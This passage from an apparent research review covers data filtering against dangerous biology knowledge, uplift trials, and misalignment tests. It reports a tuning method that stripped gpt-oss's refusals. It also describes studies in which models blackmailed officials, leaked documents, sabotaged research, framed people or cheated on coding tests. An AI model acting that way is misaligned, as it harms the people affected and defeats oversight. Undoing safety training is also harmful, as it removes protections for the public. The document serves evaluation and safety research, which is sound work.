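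The researchers trained each model only once, used a single architecture, and stopped training well short of the length the architecture's original developers used. They also measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. These are important limits, but the result is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on filtering alone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from earlier work that filtering out a whole scientific domain can be durable, while filtering out a niche topic is not. In this study, however, even a filter that removed every known viral protein in the database was easy to undo.

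Larger models might be harder to restore. If the cost grew in proportion to size, restoring a protein model with 300 billion parameters would cost up to about $8,000. If it grew with the square of the size, it would cost about $800,000. The ranges in the table don't show which estimate is closer, and nobody has trained such a model to find out.

### Compute slowdown and token filtering

Rathi and Radford used a different measure, the effective compute slowdown. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted each one's error in predicting medical text (its loss) against the computing used to train it. For each filtered model, they then used this curve to find how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

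compute slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For example, if a filtered model trained with 300 units of computing predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10, the slowdown is 30. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for the stronger version of token filtering, which uses placeholders.

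We can convert these slowdowns into model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so training compute grew roughly with the square of model size. At a slowdown of 30, the filtered model handles medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in their main series had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the models they trained. That makes it imprecise, but the difference between the two methods is very large.

 

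Token filtering works better than document filtering partly because medical text is spread across so many documents. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those weren't medical.

The models' answers changed as the slowdown would suggest. After token filtering, they scored around chance on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, with no loss in other subjects. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one model discussed temperatures below freezing. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

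### Slowdown is not recovery cost

A slowdown of 7,000 doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing, because the attacker starts with a model that has already learned grammar, general science and much else, and only has to add the missing subject. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, undoing token filtering took roughly nine times as much text as undoing document filtering, even though the slowdowns from the two methods differed by a factor of more than 200.

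Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, give the absolute amounts for similar models. They also tested a method that adds suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

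| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, recovery took about 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with filtering alone (2.09 million versus 0.10 million). This improvement grew with model size, but both amounts are small. By the six-operations rule, an H100 could process 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel, in about two seconds, and 2.09 million in less than a minute.

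These amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. The studies use different models, subjects and filters, but the difference in how they define recovery probably matters most. A model may learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns enough facts to answer questions. Researchers should therefore measure recovery on tasks that an attacker would care about, as well as on prediction error.

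### How recovery changes with model size

Rathi and Radford, like Maiwald and colleagues, find that filtering has a larger initial effect on larger models. As models grow, unfiltered ones improve faster on the removed subject than filtered ones do. In the protein study, going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation on viral mutations by 0.196 for the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for a model trained without viral proteins.

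Small-model studies may therefore understate a filter's initial effect. Tests of the 8-million-parameter protein model alone would have shown no clear effect on mutation predictions. But it would be risky to assume that the trend continues in leading models, which are far larger than any in these experiments. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that get past a filter, or from a few that a search tool provides.

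The two papers report opposite trends in recovery as models get larger. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their training tokens. Part of the difference probably comes from how they trained the models. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so the same amount of fine-tuning would be a smaller share of the total. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text.

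In Glarou and Jaggi's figures for document filtering, the number of tokens needed for recovery fell slightly between the smallest and largest models. The training text grew about ninefold, so those tokens became a much smaller share of it. But each token takes more computing in a larger model, and the total computing needed for recovery still rose about sevenfold. That total, rather than the share, determines how much an attacker has to spend.

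The protein results are also less clear for the largest models. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the 650-million-parameter model. After adjusting for this, the two models' ranges for the number of tokens needed overlap, so the share may have stopped growing.

### The strongest version of gpt-oss

A developer can also test how dangerous an attacker could make the model it plans to release, without comparing it with an unfiltered model. Wallace and colleagues did this at OpenAI before the company released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, relevant data and at most several million dollars for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The biology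 version could browse the web.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. On one biology test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to respond, while the retrained version scored higher than the human experts. The released model's score did not measure how much it could help once somebody removed the refusals.

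The retrained model was still much worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also did worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and about as well as o3 on tests run by SecureBio. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats.

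Wallace and colleagues also compared their retrained gpt-oss with other open models that attackers could already get. It was generally the most capable, but on most of the tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. They hadn't retrained the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much the release added to attackers' capabilities. Open models have become much stronger since then, so we can infer little about current releases from these findings, but the method is still good.

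The study also includes some evidence about filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The models weren't matched, so the comparison could have missed an effect. Still, half of the documents on a subject are plausibly enough to learn most of it.

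Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That isn't very reassuring, because there may be little missing knowledge to restore if the model already knows as much as o4-mini.

### If the model can search the web

Even if no one could undo the filtering, a model with search access could look up the information that was removed. People increasingly use models as agents that find and read sources on their own, and Wallace and colleagues report that browsing had substantially raised scores on biological risk tests in OpenAI's earlier work. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but acknowledges that it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it.

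Critics of filtering can also argue that it is unnecessary, because a developer whose model can search needs another safeguard to stop it from finding or using dangerous text. If that safeguard works, it should also stop the model from using dangerous knowledge it remembers.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can give a model a search tool could use the search tool directly, so the model would add little. This is convincing for simple facts, but less so when the text is easier to find than to interpret. A model can read fifty papers, identify where they conflict and explain them to a beginner, and filters are designed to leave those general abilities intact.

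Searching is also harder than remembering, because the model has to know what to look for and recognise a useful result. A model that knows little virology may do this badly. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* didn't measure how well models search, because the researchers supplied the right abstract each time. A more realistic test would give filtered and unfiltered models the same large library and compare what they find and use.

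Owners of closed models have a stronger reply because they control what the models can retrieve. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give only trusted users' sessions access to a database of sensitive biology. Rathi and Radford propose a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for approved users. The developer could make the second by training the filtered model on the removed material. The ease of restoring knowledge helps the developer here, but it is a weakness once the weights are public, because outsiders can then do the same training.

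Filtering can also make other safeguards more effective. Rathi and Radford argue that a model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives monitoring systems more to detect. Suppose a monitor misses one suspicious message in ten. A model that answers from memory may need to get only one message past it, but a filtered model might need to get four past it, three searches and an answer. If the misses were independent, all four would get through once in 10,000 attempts. They wouldn't be, because a disguise that works once will often work again, but the extra steps should still make detection more likely.

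None of this applies to someone who runs an open model on their own hardware, because they choose the search tool and can remove any monitor. The filter's value then depends on how much more the filtered model and a search engine together help them than the search engine alone.

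## Trials of what people can do with a model's help

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people who already have a search engine. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model, then compare how far each group gets with the same work.

"Uplift" has several meanings, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers specify the AI system, the outcome, the people and the comparison. Each of these can change the result. A control group without internet access would make almost any model look dangerous, because the measured uplift would include the benefit of facts that anyone can look up. Writing a plausible plan is also much easier than getting an experiment to work, and trained biologists start with more skill than beginners.

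These trials come closer to the real harm than any test of a model alone, because a person has to ask the right question, notice wrong answers, and understand good ones and carry them out by hand. Researchers can't let participants build a weapon, so even these trials use stand-ins, either harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills or plans that nobody will carry out.

### The Active Site trial

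In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest published laboratory trial of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

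Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to the AI group (77 people) or the internet group (76 people). Staff gave safety training but no technical help, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions. The organisers blocked its access to language models, email and messaging. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

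To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers had registered this measure in advance, which stopped them from afterwards choosing whichever result looked best. They later lowered the amount of virus required, but before they knew which group had done better.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI access either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

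The interval is wide because very few people succeeded. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Outside experts were also too optimistic about the participants. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

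The AI group did show signs of a benefit on individual tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), but this comparison excludes people who dropped out, so the two groups may no longer be alike.

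The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. AI probably helped a little, but the trial can't rule out that it had no effect.

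### Larger gains at the computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains when 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the share of right answers:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The novices without AI got about 5% of the problems right, which gives odds of 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives 0.219, or about 18% right. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, but novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the problems wrong. If the starting accuracy had been 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised it to 81%, or 1.6 times as high. The multiple is so large partly because novices without AI got so few problems right.

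Even so, a gain of about 12 percentage points is substantial, and on the Virology Capabilities Test the gain was 22.6 points (from 5.1% to 27.7%). There was no similar gain on the main measure in the Active Site trial. The two studies used different people and tasks, so their results don't conflict, but they suggest that success on a computer is a poor guide to success in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues offer several explanations. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was about as likely to ask for the right ones.

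Even planning doesn't always improve as much as the quality of a model's answers would suggest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, led by Amazon researchers, of an unreleased model. In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

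The researchers called an improvement "material" only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet the specialists rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of cases in chemistry and 19% in biology. A developer who had tested only the quality of the answers would probably have expected more uplift in chemistry. The standard is strict, so the lack of material uplift in the other fields doesn't mean the model gave no help.

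Gupta and colleagues also compare earlier studies, including a ten-person laboratory pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The five people with AI tended to do better, but the groups were too small to support a conclusion. There is little other laboratory evidence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on the Active Site trial to describe how much AI helps novices in the laboratory.

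*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) introduces a test of planning DNA experiments and warns that the test does not measure whether a model improves results in the lab. The test's simulator can't reproduce all the variation in materials and handling.

However, the gap can shrink or even reverse when a machine does the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model wrote scripts for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. All three attempts worked, a higher success rate than in simulation, partly because the researchers gave the model its error messages until each script ran. Three attempts are weak evidence, but manual skill will be less of an obstacle if attackers can use such robots. Models' scores on computer tests might then predict laboratory results better than they do for novices working by hand.

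### What trained scientists gain

Anthropic has run several small trials with scientists, mostly on planning. The 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 28 PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons. Anthropic gave them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Six had only the internet, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve used Mythos Preview. Graders checked each protocol for 18 kinds of critical error, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

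Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the internet group's. But even the best had two, so none would have worked. In five further runs without a human participant, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do by itself.

No protocol worked, so the number of errors is a more sensitive measure than the share of working protocols, but it doesn't show how close anyone came to success. An expert might fix two errors in an afternoon, or never find them. Anthropic also warns that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

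Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes an exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease. Six teams each paired a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams for the later Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

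With so few teams, the order could easily have changed by chance. Anthropic does not report an internet-only group for either exercise, so the results don't show how much the model contributed. Still, they suggest that a model can supply much of the specialist knowledge that a trained generalist lacks. A filter is meant to remove such knowledge, so it might hinder trained generalists more than complete beginners, who also lack laboratory skills. But trained biologists are also better at finding and reading the filtered-out papers themselves.

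A user's expertise also affects how well they can use a model. Anthropic's testers found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly argues that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts working in their own field are more likely to gain speed than new abilities.

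### How much a filter could take away

Gupta and colleagues compare 11 studies, none of which tested people using a filtered model against people using an unfiltered version of the same model. The closest case is a follow-up to their own trial. After the radiological result, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated the system that screens the model's conversations. When the researchers retested the model, it no longer exceeded their thresholds. We can't tell whether the training data contributed, because Amazon made both changes before the retest and the paper gives no figures for the retest.

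A direct test of a filter would need three groups: one with only the internet (I), one with the filtered model (F) and one with the unfiltered model (U). If each letter stands for a group's success rate, then:

share of uplift removed = (U − F) / (U − I)

For example, suppose the 13.5-point gap in growing cells was a real effect of AI. A filtered model that lowered the success rate from 68.8% to about 62% would have removed half the uplift.

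The formula also implies that a filter can't remove an advantage the unfiltered model doesn't provide. On the main measure in the Active Site trial, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group, so there was no visible uplift to remove. A trial of a filter with the same tasks and models might have shown no effect even if the filter had worked perfectly.

This is a reason to expect that a large drop in a model's test score will often have little effect on how many people succeed in the laboratory. Suppose that 60% of people can learn what they need from the internet, that a model raises this to 90%, and that a tenth of those who know enough also have the manual skill to succeed. The model then raises the success rate from 6% to 9%. A filter that removes everything useful from the model might reduce its test score to chance, but the success rate would fall by only three percentage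 points, back to 6%, because people still have the internet.

But the loss from filtering may not equal the gain from having a model. A filtered model might give confident wrong answers, and people who believed them could do worse than with the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues observed that misleading answers often hindered novices more than refusals did, since a refusal prompts people to look elsewhere. Relying on this as a safeguard would be risky, because the same errors would mislead students and doctors. Removing knowledge could also have a larger effect than the average trial suggests if the model was the only practical source of a particular fact.

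Filtering could have an even smaller effect if people already have the right source. In one test, a virology design problem, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58.2% and the group with AI scored 53.4%, with no clear difference. The researchers suspect that having the paper meant participants mainly had to read rather than search. This is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help, but it fits the open-book results in *Deep Ignorance*.

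Trials also have to use harmless tasks, and a weapons filter may not affect performance on them. Growing cells, where the AI group had its clearest advantage, is a routine skill in biology, so a careful filter would leave that knowledge in place. A trial might then find no effect on cell culture even if the filter had removed dangerous knowledge. Researchers could instead filter out the harmless subject they plan to test, much as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, but they would then have to assume that the result also applied to weapons.

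### How many people a trial would need

Suppose 6.6% of people succeed with an unfiltered model and researchers want to know whether a filter halves this to 3.3%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power), and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

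The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Here the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.0319) / 0.033², or roughly 670 people in each group. The table compares this with other possible effects:

| Success with unfiltered model | Success with filtered model | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 4.95% | about 3,100 |
| 6.6% | 3.3% | about 670 |
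| 68.8% | 55.3% | about 200 |
| 50% | 25% | about 55 |

The third row uses the success rates for growing cells, on the assumption that a filter removes the AI group's entire apparent advantage. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, so researchers should recruit more people than the formula gives. They would need still more to include an internet-only group.

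An organiser of the Active Site trial wrote in a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. At the same cost per person, a trial with 1,340 people would cost almost $17 million, though the true figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed. The organiser thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

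Counting intermediate steps makes a trial much more sensitive, because more people complete a given step than complete the whole task. Detecting a filter that halves the success rate takes about 55 people per group when the starting rate is 50%, compared with 670 when it is 6.6%. Counting steps also distinguishes someone who completes nine steps out of ten from someone who never starts. Both count as failures on the final outcome, but a filter might change how many people end up in each position.

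However, an intermediate step is another surrogate endpoint. In the Active Site trial, the AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps but did not complete the core tasks more often. A filter that slows people down on easy steps will improve the trial's results but do little to prevent harm if the hardest step stops nearly everyone anyway. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving more weight to later steps and to steps where many people fail. They should choose the weights before the trial, because afterward they could find weights that make almost any filter look good.

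### Objections to the existing trials

Critics argue that novices are the wrong people to test because they are so far from being able to build a weapon that even a very useful model may not be enough. A trained biologist may need help with only one or two steps. Gupta and colleagues defend their focus on people with little training by noting that companies' safety policies mostly concern whether a model enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a credible threat. Experts may already be able to do harm without AI.

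Novices and trained scientists both matter, but for catastrophic risk the lack of laboratory trials with trained scientists seems a serious gap. Novices are far more numerous, so a small increase in their chance of success could add up. The worst attacks, however, may depend on capable people who lack some knowledge from a neighbouring field. The METR post recommends starting pilot studies of expert uplift now, although experts are harder to recruit and success is difficult to define for new research.

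Participants may also have used the models badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outperformed novices who had access to them. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use a model well, so a trial with inexperienced users might underestimate the danger.

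Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did better at growing cells. This makes low usage a less convincing explanation, but participants may still have used the models poorly, for example by sending many unhelpful questions. In a trial of a filter, poor use could make the filtered and unfiltered models look equally harmless. Researchers could train participants for longer or pair them with experienced users of language models, as Anthropic did.

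The results also go out of date quickly. Participants in the Active Site trial used models from mid-2025, and four new leading models came out during the trial. Companies already had stronger models when Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and today's are stronger still. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how much current models help novices.

Its results for people without AI should stay useful for longer. They give later researchers a starting point, and far fewer novices succeeded than people had expected. The METR post proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do. But a company can release a model before such a trial finishes only if it can tighten the model's safeguards afterwards. It can't do that once the weights are public, so a developer who uses a data filter to justify an open-weight release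 would need the trial results first.

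## Misalignment questionnaires and how models behave

Uplift trials deal with misuse. Misalignment needs different tests, because a model that can deceive its developers may never do so. Testers have to find out what it would do given the chance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) drew this distinction in *Investigating models for misalignment* (2025) and called such tests "still nascent".

A misalignment questionnaire is the easiest test to run, and data interventions can greatly lower the share of bad choices a model makes on it. It is much less certain that they also improve the behaviour of AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools such as email or a code editor.

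### How the questionnaire works

Tice and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to write their 4,174 questions based on blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question offers one good and one bad action. The bad action always brings an advantage useful for almost any goal, such as more resources, protection from shutdown or a secretly loyal successor. The format doesn't allow requests for more information or a third action.

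A model that picks at random between two options scores 50%, and so does one that always picks the first option, because the testers present every question in both orders. A score just under 50% is therefore weak evidence of a model's inclinations. Suppose a model chooses by position on half of the questions and picks the bad action on 40% of the rest. Its score is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 40%, or 45%. If more training taught it to choose by content on every question, its score would fall to 40% with no change in what it prefers.

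### Results from four matched models

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying only what the training text contained about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text after a filter removed most documents about AI, including fiction about malicious machines such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which the researchers replaced with other web text. The remaining two learned from unfiltered text plus the synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

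The table gives the share of bad choices. The researchers wrote training documents to match the "article" questions but not the "textbook" questions.

| Training text | Article, before post-training | Textbook, before post-training | Article, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
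| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Before post-training, adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had seen almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. The added documents often show an AI considering a bad action, rejecting it and explaining why.

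The unfiltered model's 45% is close to chance, and the order of the options influenced its answers more than those of the other three models. Some of the fall from 45% to 31% could therefore come from a change in how the model handles the format, although the researchers consider the order effects small. Such a change can't explain a score of 9%, which a model can reach only by reliably telling the two actions apart and picking the good one.

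### Why matching documents matter

For each of the 2,671 article questions, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents on average in which an AI faces a similar situation and acts well. The model trained on them had seen the recommended answer to each question thousands of times. A low score on these questions might mean only that the model had learned the answers.

The 1,503 textbook questions are a better test because they had no matching documents. The share of bad choices still fell from 40% to 6%, a slightly larger relative fall than on the article questions, so memorised answers can't be the main explanation. But the two sets are closely related, since the same language model wrote both in the same format and both cover subjects such as deception and power-seeking. The result shows that the improvement extends to new questions, but not that it would extend to new kinds of work.

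Other results in the study suggest that the models learned a fairly narrow lesson. The researchers tried two collections of pure fiction, one made up of out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Both did much worse than the main documents, only some of which were fiction. Tice and colleagues think the main documents may have worked better mostly because they resembled the test questions. The documents also made little difference to the models' scores on tests of broad personality traits such as agreeableness.

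### What post-training changed

All four models then went through the same post-training. Without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), the advantage of the model with good examples over the unfiltered one shrank from 36 percentage points to 22 on the article questions, which is still a large gap. The filter's advantage shrank from 14 points to 4, but it was 10 points when the system prompt told the models that they were AI assistants, so a developer could report either 4 or 10 points for the same filter.

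The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs ended up making fewer bad choices than the unfiltered model. This resembles the 4chan result, in which training on toxic text made later detoxification more effective. Timing seems to matter, though. When the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of training, the model made bad choices about 46% of the time after post-training, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model.

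The score is also easy to lower without changing the training data. Meta's older Llama 2 7B made bad choices on 44% of the article questions with no system prompt, but on 19% when the prompt told it to be helpful, honest and harmless. With the same prompt, OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model of similar size, made bad choices on 8%, slightly fewer than the 9% for the model with good examples. OLMo 2 also did much better on ordinary ability tests, so this score may partly follow general ability, as many safety scores do.

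The researchers trained only one model per condition. Their error bars, mostly one or two percentage points, cover variation across eight versions of the prompt but leave out how much the score would change if the same model were retrained with a different random seed. Retraining variation is very unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%, but it could explain a four-point difference. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so a large company could easily afford repeats.

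The safety tax of 2 to 4 points is an average, and some losses were larger. When the good examples were present throughout training, the model lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests. The losses were smaller when the examples were added only near the end. Without repeat runs, it is hard to tell whether the examples caused the difference.

Tice and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that this kind of training is enough to make a system safe. Their models were too weak for realistic tests with tools and long tasks, and the post-training included none of the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

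### OpenAI's test of carry-over

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with three versions of a stronger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. Before the final stages of training, the researchers trained one version on the documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the documents about badly behaved AIs, and they skipped this step for the third. All three then received the same training in reasoning and scored about the same on science and programming tests.

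On the questionnaire, the version with good examples did best and the version with bad examples did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, particularly on the textbook questions, and all three versions made far fewer bad choices.

The researchers also used seven chat tests. One replayed the last turn of real ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deceptive answers, and another gave the model a reason to blackmail someone. The versions with good and bad examples scored similarly on five of the seven tests. The version with good examples did better on the blackmail test, but the version with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

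Both versions scored at least as well as the version with no extra documents on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI safety may have helped by making the subject more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in the documents behaved. That would differ from learning to imitate good examples.

The agentic tests included opportunities to break rules secretly and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The version with good examples did best on some of these tests and worst on another. On average across all the tests, the three versions did not differ significantly.

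This null result is easy to overread because the two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Added documents | About 5.5 billion tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| When | Throughout pretraining and midtraining | One stage after pretraining |
| Later training | Conversations and preferred answers, including safety examples | Reasoning, maths and coding, with no safety examples |

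The smaller amount of text may have been too little to change the model's habits. The late timing is a less convincing explanation. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in a short stage at the end of base training, the model made 15% bad choices after post-training, nearly as few as the 13% with examples throughout. (Adding them only during midtraining did leave a weaker effect, with 24% bad choices.)

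The lack of safety training could matter more. OpenAI left this training out to isolate the effect of the documents, but the documents might work mainly by making later safety training more effective. The experiment also began with a smaller gap on the questionnaire, so there was less to carry over to the agentic tests. If half of a ten-point gap carried over, the five-point difference might easily go undetected in a comparison of single training runs. The experiment didn't test a filter, so it provides no evidence about removing AI-related text.

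Still, the experiment is unusually informative about the questionnaire because it tested the same models in all three ways. The questionnaire results alone suggested a clear ranking of the three versions, but that ranking disappeared when the models did more realistic work.

### Training on the test or on the reasons

Anthropic has had more success with carry-over. In 2025, researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email and assigned them goals that conflicted with the company's plans. Some models from every developer tested blackmailed officials or leaked documents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI agent research, notes that these models had scored well on ordinary safety tests.

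In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later tried to fix this behaviour with different training data. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of scenario, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and measured how often it did so. They chose an older model because its pretraining had ended before anyone published the original scenarios.

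| Extra training data | Amount | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI acts well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the scenarios with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 3 million tokens | About 1% |

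In the advice data, a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives an opinion, so the examples look different from the test. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

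The researchers also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test didn't improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train directly on such a test. Doing so can remove the behaviour the test measures but leave most of the underlying problem in place and make it harder to detect.

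Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, showed the same pattern. It was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied more on principles and reasons.

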